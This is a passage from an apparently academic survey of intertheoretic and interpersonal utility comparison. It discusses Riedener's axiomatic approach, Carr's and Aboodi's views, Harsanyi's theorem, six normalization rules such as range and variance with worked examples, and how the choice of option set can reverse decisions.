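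The two resulting theories also give different reasons for their shared ranking. On one, killing is wrong because it reduces welfare, while on the other it also violates a special obligation to the victim. It would be fitting for Sophie to feel disappointed if relationships lost their value, and to feel a new connection with strangers if they gained it. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a theory includes both a ranking and an account of why things are good or bad, so the arbitrary-unit argument starts from a false premise.

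The example is persuasive, but it may work by matching theories where they agree. The factor of three comes from comparing both new theories with Sophie's old one. If two people had always been utilitarians, it would be much less clear what made one's version three times as strong as the other's. Counting reasons would not be enough, because two weak reasons against killing can together be no stronger than one strong reason.

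If there were a universal scale, an agent comparing prioritarianism with utilitarianism would face many prioritarian theories of different strengths and would divide its credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues think we have useful intuitions about how to do this. A version on which an extra year for someone in a rich country matters a million times as much as utilitarianism says deserves much less credence than one on which it matters about the same. The agent could then average over the versions, using the scale's unit. But versions with very large stakes could still dominate the average, as with Baker's amplifications.

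### Getting comparisons from preferences under uncertainty

Riedener starts instead with which prospects are better given the agent's moral uncertainty. The method comes from work on ordinary uncertainty. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts. His framework assumes that the utility of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world is actual. Riedener's example of choosing between a hike and reading at home challenges this assumption, because a hike is less pleasant in the rain. One can count "hiking in the rain" and "hiking in the sun" as different outcomes, but then Savage's method requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that leads to a rainy hike on a sunny day.

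State-dependent utility theory lets the utility of the hike vary with the weather instead. But then we can no longer separate the hiker's probabilities from her utilities by her choices alone. Suppose she thinks rain has a probability of 50%, and that hiking would be 2 units worse than reading if it rains and 1 unit better if it is sunny. The possible loss then counts twice as much as the possible gain (0.5 × 2 against 0.5 × 1). If she instead thought rain had a probability of 25% and would make hiking 6 units worse, the ratio would be the same (0.25 × 6 against 0.75 × 1), and so would her choice. For the same reason, when the uncertainty is about theories of value rather than weather, we can infer only the product of credence and scale from an agent's choices.

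Edi Karni and David Schmeidler published a theorem in 1980 that avoids the problem by using more preferences. Its prospects give a probability to each combination of a state and an outcome, so the person must also compare prospects on which rain has different probabilities. Riedener replaces the states with theories of value and requires three things:

- The ranking of options on each theory meets the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.
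- The ranking of prospects in light of moral uncertainty meets them too.
- A Pareto condition holds for prospects that give each theory the same probability. If one is at least as good as another on every theory with positive probability, and better on at least one, it is better overall. If they are equally good on all of them, they are equally good overall.

It follows that there is a utility function u(i, x) that assigns a number to outcome x on theory i, and that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value of u is higher. Any change of scale or zero point must now apply to all theories together. Riedener uses this function to define comparisons between theories. A difference on one theory is twice as large as a difference on another when the corresponding difference in u is twice as large.

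Suppose a pill can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. Helping the person is better on a speciesist theory, and helping the animal is better on a non-speciesist one. This gives four combinations of choice and true theory. Let the best be helping the animal when the non-speciesist theory is true, with a utility of 1, and the worst be helping the animal when the speciesist theory is true, with a utility of 0. Each of the other two is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. Suppose the chances of the best in those lotteries are as follows:

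| | Help the person | Help the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesist theory is true | 0.4 | 0 |
| Non-speciesist theory is true | 0.3 | 1 |

The two actions differ in value by 0.4 on the speciesist theory and by 0.7 on the non-speciesist theory. An agent should therefore help the animal if its credence in the non-speciesist theory is above 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7), or about 36%.

As with the shopper's apples and bananas, nobody ever faces the choices behind this table. Riedener accepts that the prospects are unnatural but thinks they are conceivable. For example, a demon could build a button that benefits a person if the speciesist theory is true and an animal if a utilitarian theory is. It also seems plausible that helping an animal is better in a world where animals matter more.

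Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) presents the theorem both as an explanation of what intertheoretic comparisons mean and as an argument for maximizing expected value. The theorem rules out My Favourite Theory, which violates the Pareto condition, and a cautious agent that gives extra weight to avoiding very bad results on any one theory. Suppose such an agent finds two theories equally likely and averages the square roots of their values. Action x is worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, while action y is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. The agent scores x at about 2.8 and y at about 2.7, but it scores a coin toss between them at about 3.9, because the toss is worth about 15 on each theory. It therefore prefers the toss to either action. Independence forbids this preference, because it implies that mixing a better action with a worse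 one cannot produce something better than both. But someone who thinks every theory deserves a chance might like the coin toss, and would then have a reason to reject Independence.

A sceptic is more likely to reject Completeness. If happiness and virtue are incomparable, then some prospects that combine them with different theories cannot be ranked, and the theorem does not apply. It therefore doesn't prove that theories are comparable. Riedener concludes that its conditions hold only when theories are fully comparable and none takes absolute priority over another. He also develops a version without Completeness for theories that are only roughly comparable.

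In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) argues that the ranking of prospects is determined by an ideal deliberation, governed by norms of reasonable belief, about what one ought to do given one's moral uncertainty. On this view, comparisons between theories result from that deliberation and do not exist independently of people who are morally uncertain. Riedener thinks this account needs less metaphysics than some of its rivals.

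MacAskill and colleagues object to a similar suggestion by Ross, and their objection also bears on constructivism. Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems right for her to give because so much more would be at stake if Singer were correct, but Ross's suggestion reverses this by explaining the stakes in terms of what she ought to do. A constructivist could reply that Kate can begin with convictions about both the stakes and what to do, and adjust each in light of the other. But two reasonable people who start with different convictions may then end with different exchange rates between the same two theories. In that case, an agent acting for one of them could use that person's rate, but an agent acting for both would have to decide between the two rates.

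### Can an agent do without theories?

Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent should divide its credence among hypotheses about how good each option really is, on the correct measure of value, whatever that is, rather than among theories. For example, it might give some credence to eating fish being acceptable, some to its being wrong but not evil, and some to its being monstrous. The agent defines these hypotheses in relation to one another, so they share a unit from the start and the agent never has to compare theories.

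Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that averaging is unproblematic once the hypotheses share a unit, but asks what could justify someone in reaching such hypotheses. In the paper's example, Extani is unsure whether he may eat fish because he cannot decide between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He then finds a blog on which Singer recommends maximizing one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing another. He can now set the theories aside and consider only the two functions, but he still has no reason to believe they use the same unit.

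Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems to her hardly to matter compared with human concerns, but she also suspects that this intuition comes from prejudice. She first supposes that the intuition is right and assigns 1 to eating a fish, −1 to the frustration of avoiding it, and 0 to something neutral. She then supposes that the intuition is wrong and keeps the same unit. The frustration would be the same, so avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth −6. With equal credences, avoiding the fish averages −1 and eating it averages −2.5, so she should avoid it.

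Aboodi argues that Inti's comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself and had good reason to keep the frustration fixed. Calling them theories wouldn't change that. Her figure of −6 is only a guess, but her decision would be the same for any value below −3. An agent that took its candidate utility functions from the books of different philosophers would be in Extani's position, and Carr's proposal would not supply the missing unit. The proposal works best for doubts that a single person can state in terms of something she already understands.

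### Theories that only rank options

The theories discussed so far all assign numerical values. Carr calls comparing such theories the easy problem, and the hard problem arises when a theory only ranks options. Suppose someone can donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A theory that only ranks these options cannot represent the bombing as much worse than the smaller donation, or the smaller donation as only slightly worse than the larger one. Carr thinks this is absurd and that it may never be rational to have any credence in such a theory.

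A more plausible theory might be precise about some differences in value and vague about others. Carr represents such a theory with a set of utility functions. The whole set describes the theory, rather than a single correct function that nobody has identified, just as the latitude of Chile is a range (17 to 56 degrees south). One common rule for such cases, due to Isaac Levi, permits an action if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the set.

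With two vague theories, an agent must also decide which of their utility functions to combine. Suppose two theories are equally likely. On the first, actions A and B are worth either 5 and 1 or 0 and 2, and on the second they are worth either 4 and 1 or 0 and 2. If the agent combines the first pair of values from each theory, A averages 4.5 and B averages 1. If it combines the second pairs, A averages 0 and B averages 2, so Levi's rule permits both actions. But if it combines the first pair from one theory with the second pair from the other, A averages 2.5 or 2 and B averages 1.5, so the rule permits only A. Carr constructs an example with the same averages and finds no basis in either theory for choosing which combinations to use, even if the theories share a scale.

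Allowing every combination can discard information, even though it seems neutral. Suppose two theories are vague about the value of self-realization in exactly the same way, but happiness adds extra value on only one of them. An outcome with both goods is then definitely better on that theory than on the other, yet some combinations imply the opposite. Carr prefers to assign credence directly to claims about how the options compare, including vague ones, such as that A is definitely better than B although neither has an exact value. When a theory supplies only a ranking, most rules of this kind forbid little more than actions for which some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in one, so the agent gets almost no guidance.

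### From theories to people

The arbitrary-unit argument is in one respect stronger when the candidates are guesses about one person's preferences. A candidate that an agent infers from her choices may be only a ranking, with no account of why things are good. The agent then cannot use Sophie's kind of reason to argue that one candidate is a stronger version of another.

Matching is easier, though, because guesses about one person's tastes usually have a lot in common, and she can often keep something fixed across them, as Inti did with her frustration. Constructivism is also more plausible here, since her considered view of how to weigh the candidates may be all there is to get right.

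When the candidates describe different people, the closest parallel to Riedener's theorem is one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries, and also society's, meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant):

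**W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(x)**

If society also prefers whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, it can use positive weights, but the assumptions don't restrict the weights further. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by 1 and lowers Bob's by 2. Society rejects the policy if the weights are equal but accepts it if Ann's weight is three times Bob's. Both weightings satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, and because the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary, there is no special reason to consider equal weights impartial.

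Riedener's theorem yields definite comparisons by starting with a complete ranking of prospects across theories. An equally complete social ranking would usually determine Harsanyi's weights too, for any given choice of individual scales, but the purpose of the weights was to produce that ranking.

In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. She must compare being Ann in one situation with being Bob in another. Formally, she is uncertain about who she will be, as the hiker was uncertain about the weather, and her preferences put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree about such comparisons, but his axioms do not guarantee it, and two observers who disagreed would choose different policies.

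We at least have evidence about people that we lack about theories. Ann and Bob have similar bodies, so if both break a leg, we can reasonably think it hurts them about equally, whatever their choices between lotteries. MacAskill and colleagues rely on this kind of common sense when they argue that we can sometimes compare two moral views by how strongly a conscientious believer in each would feel.

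Following the most credible theory looks much worse when the rule is applied to people, because the largest group would decide everything. But giving Ann's and Bob's utilities the same spread might be a fair way to share influence between them, even if it misrepresents how much each has to gain.

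## Which normalization rules have been proposed, and can one be justified?

An agent can give Ann's and Bob's utilities the same spread using only their utility functions, a set of options and a measure of spread. Economists and philosophers have proposed several measures, which apply equally well to rival moral theories and to guesses about one person's preferences. Under each rule, the agent divides each candidate function's utilities by their spread across the options, so that every candidate has a spread of 1. It then averages the rescaled utilities, weighted by its credence in each candidate. Different measures of spread can lead the agent to different actions.

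### Six measures of spread

Let u(x) be the value of option x on some candidate, n the number of options, and s the spread by which the agent divides. Six rules define s as follows:

- Range: s = max u − min u
- Max-mean: s = max u − mean u
- Mean-min: s = mean u − min u
- Variance: s = √[Σₓ (u(x) − mean u)² / n]
- Mean absolute difference: s = the average of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of options
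- Median deviation (in full, mean absolute deviation from the median): s = Σₓ |u(x) − median u| / n

The variance rule divides each candidate utility function by its standard deviation, which gives every candidate a variance of 1. If a candidate assigns the same utility to every option, its standard deviation is zero and the agent cannot divide by it. But such a candidate has no effect on the choice, so the agent can leave it unscaled.

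The range rule, which economists call the zero-one rule, is the oldest. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, and that the idea arguably dates back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose method of measuring utility with lotteries already puts one option at 0 and another at 1. Ted Lockhart applied the rule to moral theories in 2000 as the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". According to MacAskill and colleagues, he defended it as a principle of fair competition, like counting all votes equally however strongly the voters feel.

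Max-mean and mean-min entered the literature through arguments that the range rule is arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that giving everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1 is not uniquely fair, because one could just as well give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. If everyone has the same number of options, Sen's alternative is the mean-min rule. Andrew Sepielli asked in 2013 why Lockhart had equalized the maximum and the minimum instead of, say, the mean and the maximum.

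William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord added the other three rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, and tentatively defended variance as the best of the six. More rules are possible. For example, Leicht (2023) proposes that every theory's values should add up to the same total, by analogy with elections in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the contenders. The total depends on where zero is set, so this rule also needs a zero point for each candidate. If the worst option is set to zero, the rule is the same as Sen's.

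### What would someone pay to take control?

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Stuart Armstrong interprets most of these measures as prices. Suppose someone has the utility function u, and somebody else is about to make a decision for her. She can pay in utility to change who decides, which means she accepts something bad outside this decision in return for a better result within it.

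If an enemy is about to choose the worst option for her, she would pay up to max u − min u, the range, to choose for herself. If the choice is going to be random, she would pay up to max u − mean u to choose for herself. She would pay up to mean u − min u to replace the enemy with a random choice. The mean absolute difference is what she would pay, on average, to get the better of two randomly drawn options when she is about to be given the worse one.

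Median deviation can be interpreted as a willingness to pay. With an even number of options, it is half of what an agent would pay to replace a random option from the worse half with a random option from the better half. Armstrong finds no such interpretation for variance, which depends on the square of utility.

Each rule divides a candidate utility function by the value that function places on a particular kind of control, which makes that control worth 1 under every candidate. The rule therefore assumes that this control should be worth the same under all of them. The range rule equalizes the value of protection from an enemy, which seems odd when the agent has no enemy.

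### One lie under six rules

The choice of rule can matter a great deal even in a small example. Suppose that an agent has two candidates. On the rule-based candidate, all that matters is whether the agent tells the truth. On the results-based candidate, all that matters is what happens afterwards. The agent computes the scales over six options:

| | A (lie) | B (lie) | C (lie) | D (truth) | E (truth) | F (truth) |
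|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Results-based candidate | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Today only B and E are available, so the agent must decide whether to break the rule to improve the results from 4 to 6. The other four options matter only because they help set the scales.

Under the range rule, the agent divides the rule-based candidate's numbers by 1 and the results-based candidate's by 10. Lying then loses 1 on the rule-based candidate's scale and gains 2/10 on the results-based candidate's, so the breach weighs five times as much as the improvement. If the agent has credence p in the rule-based candidate, it tells the truth when 5p > 1 − p, or p > 1/6. More generally, if the breach weighs r times as much as the improvement, the agent tells the truth when p > 1/(1 + r).

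| Rule | Spread, rule-based | Spread, results-based | Weight of the breach relative to the improvement | Credence above which the agent tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 5 | 17% |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.6 | 3.73 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Variance | 0.5 | 2.94 | 2.9 | 25% |
| Median deviation | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 33% |

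An agent with 20% credence in the rule-based candidate would tell the truth under the first three rules and lie under the others. At 30%, it would lie only under median deviation. If it used the original numbers without normalizing them, the breach would weigh half as much as the improvement, and the agent would lie unless its credence was above 67%.

The results-based candidate has one very good option, one very bad one and four in the middle. Its range depends only on the two extremes, while its median deviation also reflects how close together the other four are. The rule-based candidate has no options in the middle, so its median deviation is large compared with its range. Max-mean and mean-min agree with the range rule here only because each candidate's numbers lie symmetrically around their mean.

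Now suppose all six options are available and the two candidates are equally likely. The agent will choose A, the lie with the best results, or D, the truth with the best results. Choosing D gives up 5 units of results to avoid one breach. Avoiding a breach is worth 10 units of results under the range rule, about 6.2 under mean absolute difference, 5.9 under variance and 4 under median deviation. The agent therefore lies only under median deviation, so the rules can lead to different choices even when the candidates are equally likely.

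### Judging the rules by cases

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge the rules by the principle of equal say. They distinguish three purposes a rule might have: representing how theories really compare, overriding the true comparison to stop theories with enormous stakes from dominating, or providing a scale for theories that have no true comparison. They think equal say is clearly relevant to the last two purposes but disagree among themselves about the first. MacAskill and colleagues defend the principle only for theories that cannot be compared, where there is no true difference in stakes for the rule to misrepresent.

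The case against max-mean and mean-min is that each favours one of two mirror-image kinds of theory, when it is hard to see why either kind should have more influence than the other. Max-mean favours what the three philosophers call Top-Heavy theories, on which most options are about equally good and a few are terrible. Mean-min favours Bottom-Heavy theories, on which most options are about equally bad and a few are wonderful.

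With six options, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose a Top-Heavy theory gives one option 0 and the other five 1, while a Bottom-Heavy theory gives that same option 1 and the other five 0. Max-mean divides the Top-Heavy utilities by 1/6 and the Bottom-Heavy utilities by 5/6, so the gap between the disputed option and the rest becomes 6 on the Top-Heavy theory and 1.2 on the Bottom-Heavy theory. The agent then takes the disputed option only if its credence in the Bottom-Heavy theory is above 83%. Under mean-min, the threshold is 17%, and under the other four rules it is 50%.

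MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the range rule because of what it implies for Sophie, a woman who has a murderer at her door and can save her family by lying. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. Under the range rule, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as a move from the best possible outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If each life counts as one unit, that is a difference of 20 billion, so Sophie should not lie to save fewer than about 200 million lives. Even if her credence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million, a lie would still weigh as much as 200 lives and she should let her family die, which they find incredible.

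They point out that variance, mean absolute difference and median deviation all reduce the influence of a theory like absolutism, which sorts options into two groups, relative to a theory with a few extreme options. But this may not be enough to help Sophie. Suppose that half of all options involve a lie, and that one option in a million reaches a utilitarian limit, split evenly between the upper and lower limits, with all other options close to the middle. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about 10 million lives, and a lie lowers an option's value by two standard deviations on the absolutist theory. With her 1% credence in absolutism, Sophie should not lie to save fewer than about 200,000 lives under variance, 400 under mean absolute difference or 200 under median deviation.

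All three improve on 200 million, but Sophie still abandons her family. Under the variance rule, she may lie to save four relatives only if fewer than about one option in 2.5 quadrillion reaches a limit. The case therefore counts against the range rule, but it supports the alternatives only if extreme options are very rare.

The alternatives to the range rule can also let a theory with very low credence settle a decision because it rarely finds any difference between options. For example, a theory might hold that all options are equally good except for one in a million, which is wrong. When that option comes up, the stakes on this theory are 1 under the range rule, 1,000 under variance, about 500,000 under mean absolute difference and 1,000,000 under median deviation. If a second theory has exactly one unit of spread at stake and disagrees, the first theory settles the decision when its credence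 is above 50% under the range rule, about one in a thousand under variance, or about one in a million under median deviation.

A theory that is indifferent about nearly everything should perhaps determine the choice on the one matter it covers. But median deviation allows this at a credence so low that the result looks like fanaticism. Variance is a compromise among these rules, since it is less dominated by extremes than the range and gives less weight to theories about rare acts than median deviation does.

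### Distance from indifference

Besides examples, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two formal definitions of equal say and work out which rule satisfies each.

The first definition relies on "uniform" theories, on which all options are equally good. A uniform theory never affects the decision, so the definition measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. With two options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the uniform theories form the diagonal line on which both coordinates are equal. For a theory that gives the options 4 and 1, the nearest point on the line is (2.5, 2.5), at a distance of about 2.1. For one that gives them −4 and 1, the nearest point is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of about 3.5. The second theory has more influence until the agent rescales both to the same distance from the line.

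The same construction works for any finite number n of options, with one dimension for each. The nearest uniform theory assigns every option the original theory's mean value, and the distance between the two theories is the original's standard deviation multiplied by √n. Since n is the same for every theory, equalizing these distances also equalizes the variances.

This result assumes that distance means ordinary straight-line distance. A more general formula for the distance between a theory u and a uniform theory with value c is

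**(Σₓ |u(x) − c|ᵏ)^(1/k)**

with c chosen to make the distance as small as possible. Straight-line distance has k = 2. With k = 1, the distance is the sum of the separate gaps, as when one walks along the blocks of a city grid. The best c is then the median, and the agent should equalize median deviations. As k grows towards infinity, only the largest gap matters. The best c is halfway between the best and worst options, and the agent should equalize ranges. The example of the lie shows the effect of k:

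| Kind of distance | Rule-based candidate | Results-based candidate | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps (k = 1) | 3 | 12 | Median deviation |
| Straight line (k = 2) | 1.2 | 7.2 | Variance |
| Largest gap (k = ∞) | 0.5 | 5 | Range |

The argument rules out max-mean and mean-min, but the choice of k determines which of the other rules follows. The three philosophers point out that k = 2 is the only value that treats all directions in the space alike, but accept that this does not settle which k to use.

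It is not obvious that all directions should count alike, because moving along one axis changes the value of one option, while moving diagonally changes several at once. The dispute is over whether these changes add equally to a theory's influence. The philosophers also describe equal say as giving each theory the same amount of credit to spend on moving its values away from uniformity. If there are many options and a theory spends credit on each one it moves, moving two should use twice as much credit as moving one. It does when k = 1, but when k = 2 the second move adds only about 40%, so the credit description, taken literally, supports median deviation.

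### The power of a little more credence

The other definition of equal say comes from the study of elections, where a person's voting power is the probability that her vote decides the result if every combination of other people's votes is equally likely. Moral theories have credences instead of votes, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask what happens when an agent that doesn't know how it will divide the rest of its credence adds a very small amount to one theory.

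Suppose the agent prefers option y to option x, but x is better than y by d on the theory in question. Raising the agent's credence in that theory by p shifts the comparison towards x by about p × d, so the agent switches to x only if y's lead was smaller than that. For example, if the lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, then with p = 0.01 and d = 2 the agent switches if the lead is below 0.02, a probability of 0.2%. With d = 4, the probability is 0.4%.

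The probability of changing the decision is therefore proportional to d. If all pairs of options are equally likely to be in close competition, a theory's overall probability of changing the decision is proportional to its average d over all pairs. Making this probability equal for every theory leads to the mean absolute difference rule.

But for a utilitarian, making the right decision about a million lives matters much more than making the right one about a pinprick. The three philosophers therefore prefer to count the size of an improvement, as judged by the theory, as well as its probability. Switching from y to x is an improvement of d, and the probability of the switch is proportional to d, so the expected improvement is proportional to d². In the numerical example, it is 0.2% × 2 = 0.004 when d is 2, and 0.4% × 4 = 0.016 when d is 4. The average of d² over all pairs is proportional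 to the variance, so equalizing expected improvement across theories leads to the variance rule.

This argument needs a scale for measuring the improvement, but the purpose of the rule was to find a scale. The philosophers therefore require the agent to measure improvements on the same scale that it uses to choose. The result depends heavily on this requirement, although they remark that it does not sound like a strong constraint. If we instead measured each improvement as a fraction of the gap between the theory's best and worst options, equalizing the expected improvement would require multiplying each theory's numbers by that gap divided by the theory's average d². In the example of the lie, the breach would then weigh only 1.7 times as much as the improvement in results, and the agent would lie unless its credence in the rule-based candidate was above 37%. Under the variance rule, the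 breach would weigh 2.9 times as much, and the threshold would be 25%.

The proof also assumes that the agent's other credences favour no option over any other. This is reasonable for a rule chosen before anyone knows what the agent believes, but it will rarely be true of an actual agent. Suppose most of the agent's credence is in theories that count lives. The close decisions will then mostly be between options that save similar numbers of lives. A theory that assigns very different values to those options will change many decisions, while another theory with the same variance may distinguish mainly between options that save very different numbers, and so change few. Normalizing by variance gives the two theories equal influence only on average over all the beliefs the agent might have had.

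MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that variance is the best of these rules because it is the only one both arguments support, and because each argument leads to it under what they consider the most natural assumptions. This agreement is less impressive because each argument can also support other rules. The distance argument supports range or median deviation if one measures distance differently, and the voting argument supports mean absolute difference if one counts decisions without regard to their importance. The voting argument seems better, since it connects a theory's scale to what the agent actually does. It gives anyone who thinks influence should include the importance of the decisions a theory can change a good reason to choose variance over mean absolute difference.

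### Measuring from a random choice

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong starts from a different idea of fairness. He had long preferred max-mean because it gives every utility function an equal chance to move the outcome away from a random choice and towards its best option. This has a natural appeal for an agent trying to achieve something. The worst possible outcome plays no part, and max u − mean u is also the expected utility an agent would gain by learning its utility function if it would otherwise have to choose at random.

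The mirror-image theories show a drawback of this idea. On the Top-Heavy theory, a random choice is already nearly as good as the best one, so the agent magnifies the small gap between them. As a result, two equally likely theories that disagree about a single option have very unequal power over whether the agent takes it. One could accept this as correct if influence means the ability to improve on chance.

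Armstrong also worries that it is unclear what a random choice is for a program that acts by producing text, since random typing would produce a short command more often than a long one. His more fundamental worry is that a random choice includes options that would be foolish under every candidate. He therefore suggests replacing the random choice with a "random dictator", which picks one candidate at random, using the agent's credences as the probabilities, and then does whatever is best under that candidate. The spread s becomes the value of a candidate's best option minus the expected value, under that same candidate, of the random dictator's choice.

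This gives likely candidates a double advantage, as Armstrong notices. Suppose that each of two candidates assigns 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's, and that the agent has credences of 60% and 40% in them. The random dictator's choice is worth 0.6 on the first candidate and 0.4 on the second, so s is 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Dividing each credence by its s gives weights of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into odds of 9 to 4. In this example the rule always squares the odds, so credences of 90% and 10% give weights of 81 to 1. An agent whose credences are already right has no reason to square the odds. Armstrong is unsure how serious the problem is, and finds that the obvious repairs make the agent's utility function jump suddenly as its credences change.

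### The economists' case for the range rule

Economists have a different argument for the rule that did worst in Sophie's case. The rule scales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Economists call adding up these scaled utilities relative utilitarianism. The argument supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's choice among the available options not depend on how people feel about any others. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by allowing society to respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only method that meets the weaker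 conditions.

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example by Pearce to show why Arrow's condition is too strict. Someone must choose between x and y for five children. Four prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we look only at how each child ranks x and y, x wins by four to one. But suppose we also consider outcomes in which one of the other children dies, and give each child's death 0 and the best outcome 1. Then the extra toy is worth perhaps 0.001 to each of the four, while the cure is worth nearly 1 to the fifth. Comparing x and y with outcomes that aren't available thus shows that y is better.

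Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler route to the same result. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum with positive weights, measure everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and add three axioms about the weights:

- Separability: the weight of one person relative to another depends only on the preferences of those two people. This prevents society from giving someone extra weight because her tastes are unlike everyone else's.
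- Invariance: the relative weights stay the same when people change their minds only about a "redundant" option, one that each person regards, before and after the change, as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. This prevents society from giving someone less weight because it disapproves of her tastes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which preferences.

Separability implies that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences. Invariance then makes the weight the same whatever those preferences are, and anonymity makes it the same for everyone. The result is the range rule. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

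The invariance axiom separates the range rule from the variance rule. In the example of the lie, suppose that the two candidates belong to two members of a larger group, all of whom regard option C as redundant. The rule-based member considers C exactly as good as A, since both are lies, and the results-based member values C at 5, the same as an even chance of A or F. If the results-based member then decides that C is worth 9, C is still equivalent to a lottery between A and F, so invariance requires the relative weights to stay the same. The range rule leaves them unchanged. Under the variance rule, the results-based member's standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 3.3, and the breach now weighs 3.3 times as much as the step from 4 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about lying or about that step.

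Sophie's case depends on this point. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to the range rule because it ignores how a theory distributes the options between its best and its worst. Under the invariance axiom, the agent may not take that distribution into account, so their objection is incompatible with the axiom. Anyone who finds the axiom compelling must accept that a theory that sorts all options into two groups will have a great deal of influence.

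The axiom is stronger than the word "redundant" suggests. Suppose two people have opposite favourites, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to each. Each values the compromise the same as a 90% chance of their own favourite, so it counts as redundant. Yet it can be the most important option available, because no single lottery between the two favourites is worth more than 0.5 to both. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and say the result does not depend on whether the axioms are plausible as ethical principles.

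The theorem also needs adapting before it can be applied to candidates with unequal credences. A simple way is to treat credences of 60% and 40% as a society of 100 people, 60 of whom share one utility function and 40 the other. Börgers and Choo's version excludes societies in which two people have identical preferences, but Peitler and Schlag's allows them, so it would work here if there were at least 204 possible options.

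Even among people, equal ranges can look unfair. Critics point to cases such as one by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person both face small gambles over a dollar. If those gambles are the only options, the rule gives the dollar the same importance for both. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, defenders reply that the rule treats people's best options as equally important, and likewise their worst, as a matter of fairness, without assuming that everyone enjoys their best option equally.

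Fleurbaey and Zuber add a problem about attitudes to risk. Suppose incomes run from zero to some maximum, and one person's utility rises in proportion to income while a more cautious person's rises with its square root. If both utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an extra dollar does more good for the cautious person when both have less than a quarter of the maximum, and more good for the other person when both have more. The change comes at $25,000 if the maximum is $100,000, and at $250,000 if it is $1 million. Who should get the dollar can therefore depend on the maximum income, even if neither person will ever have it.

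Another proposal gives everyone's utility function the same slope at the poverty line, so that an extra dollar there counts equally for all. If everyone dislikes risk, this gives every person below the line priority over every person above it. Like Christiano's proposal to give a dollar the same value on every candidate utility function, this rule requires a good that every candidate values. That is a fair assumption when people are dividing income, but the rule-based candidate gives income no value, so it has no slope to equalize.

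## Over which options should the scale be computed?

The six rules all measure a candidate's spread over a set of options, so the agent must know which options are in the set. Every rule except the range rule also needs a measure, which gives each option a weight. Adding one option can reverse the agent's decision, even if the agent would never take that option.

Suppose an agent normalizes by range and has these two candidates:

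| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, both candidates have a range of 1 and A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. When C becomes available, candidate 1's range grows to 10 and candidate 2's stays at 1. Rescaling each candidate so that its worst option is at 0 and its best is at 1 now puts A only 0.1 above B on candidate 1. A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.945. C scores 0, but adding it changes the agent's choice from A to B.

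A less terrible C would also make B win, as long as its value on candidate 1 is below about −0.22. The other five rules also switch from A to B in this example. Adding an option D, worth 0 on candidate 1 and −9 on candidate 2, would make the ranges equal again, and A would win.

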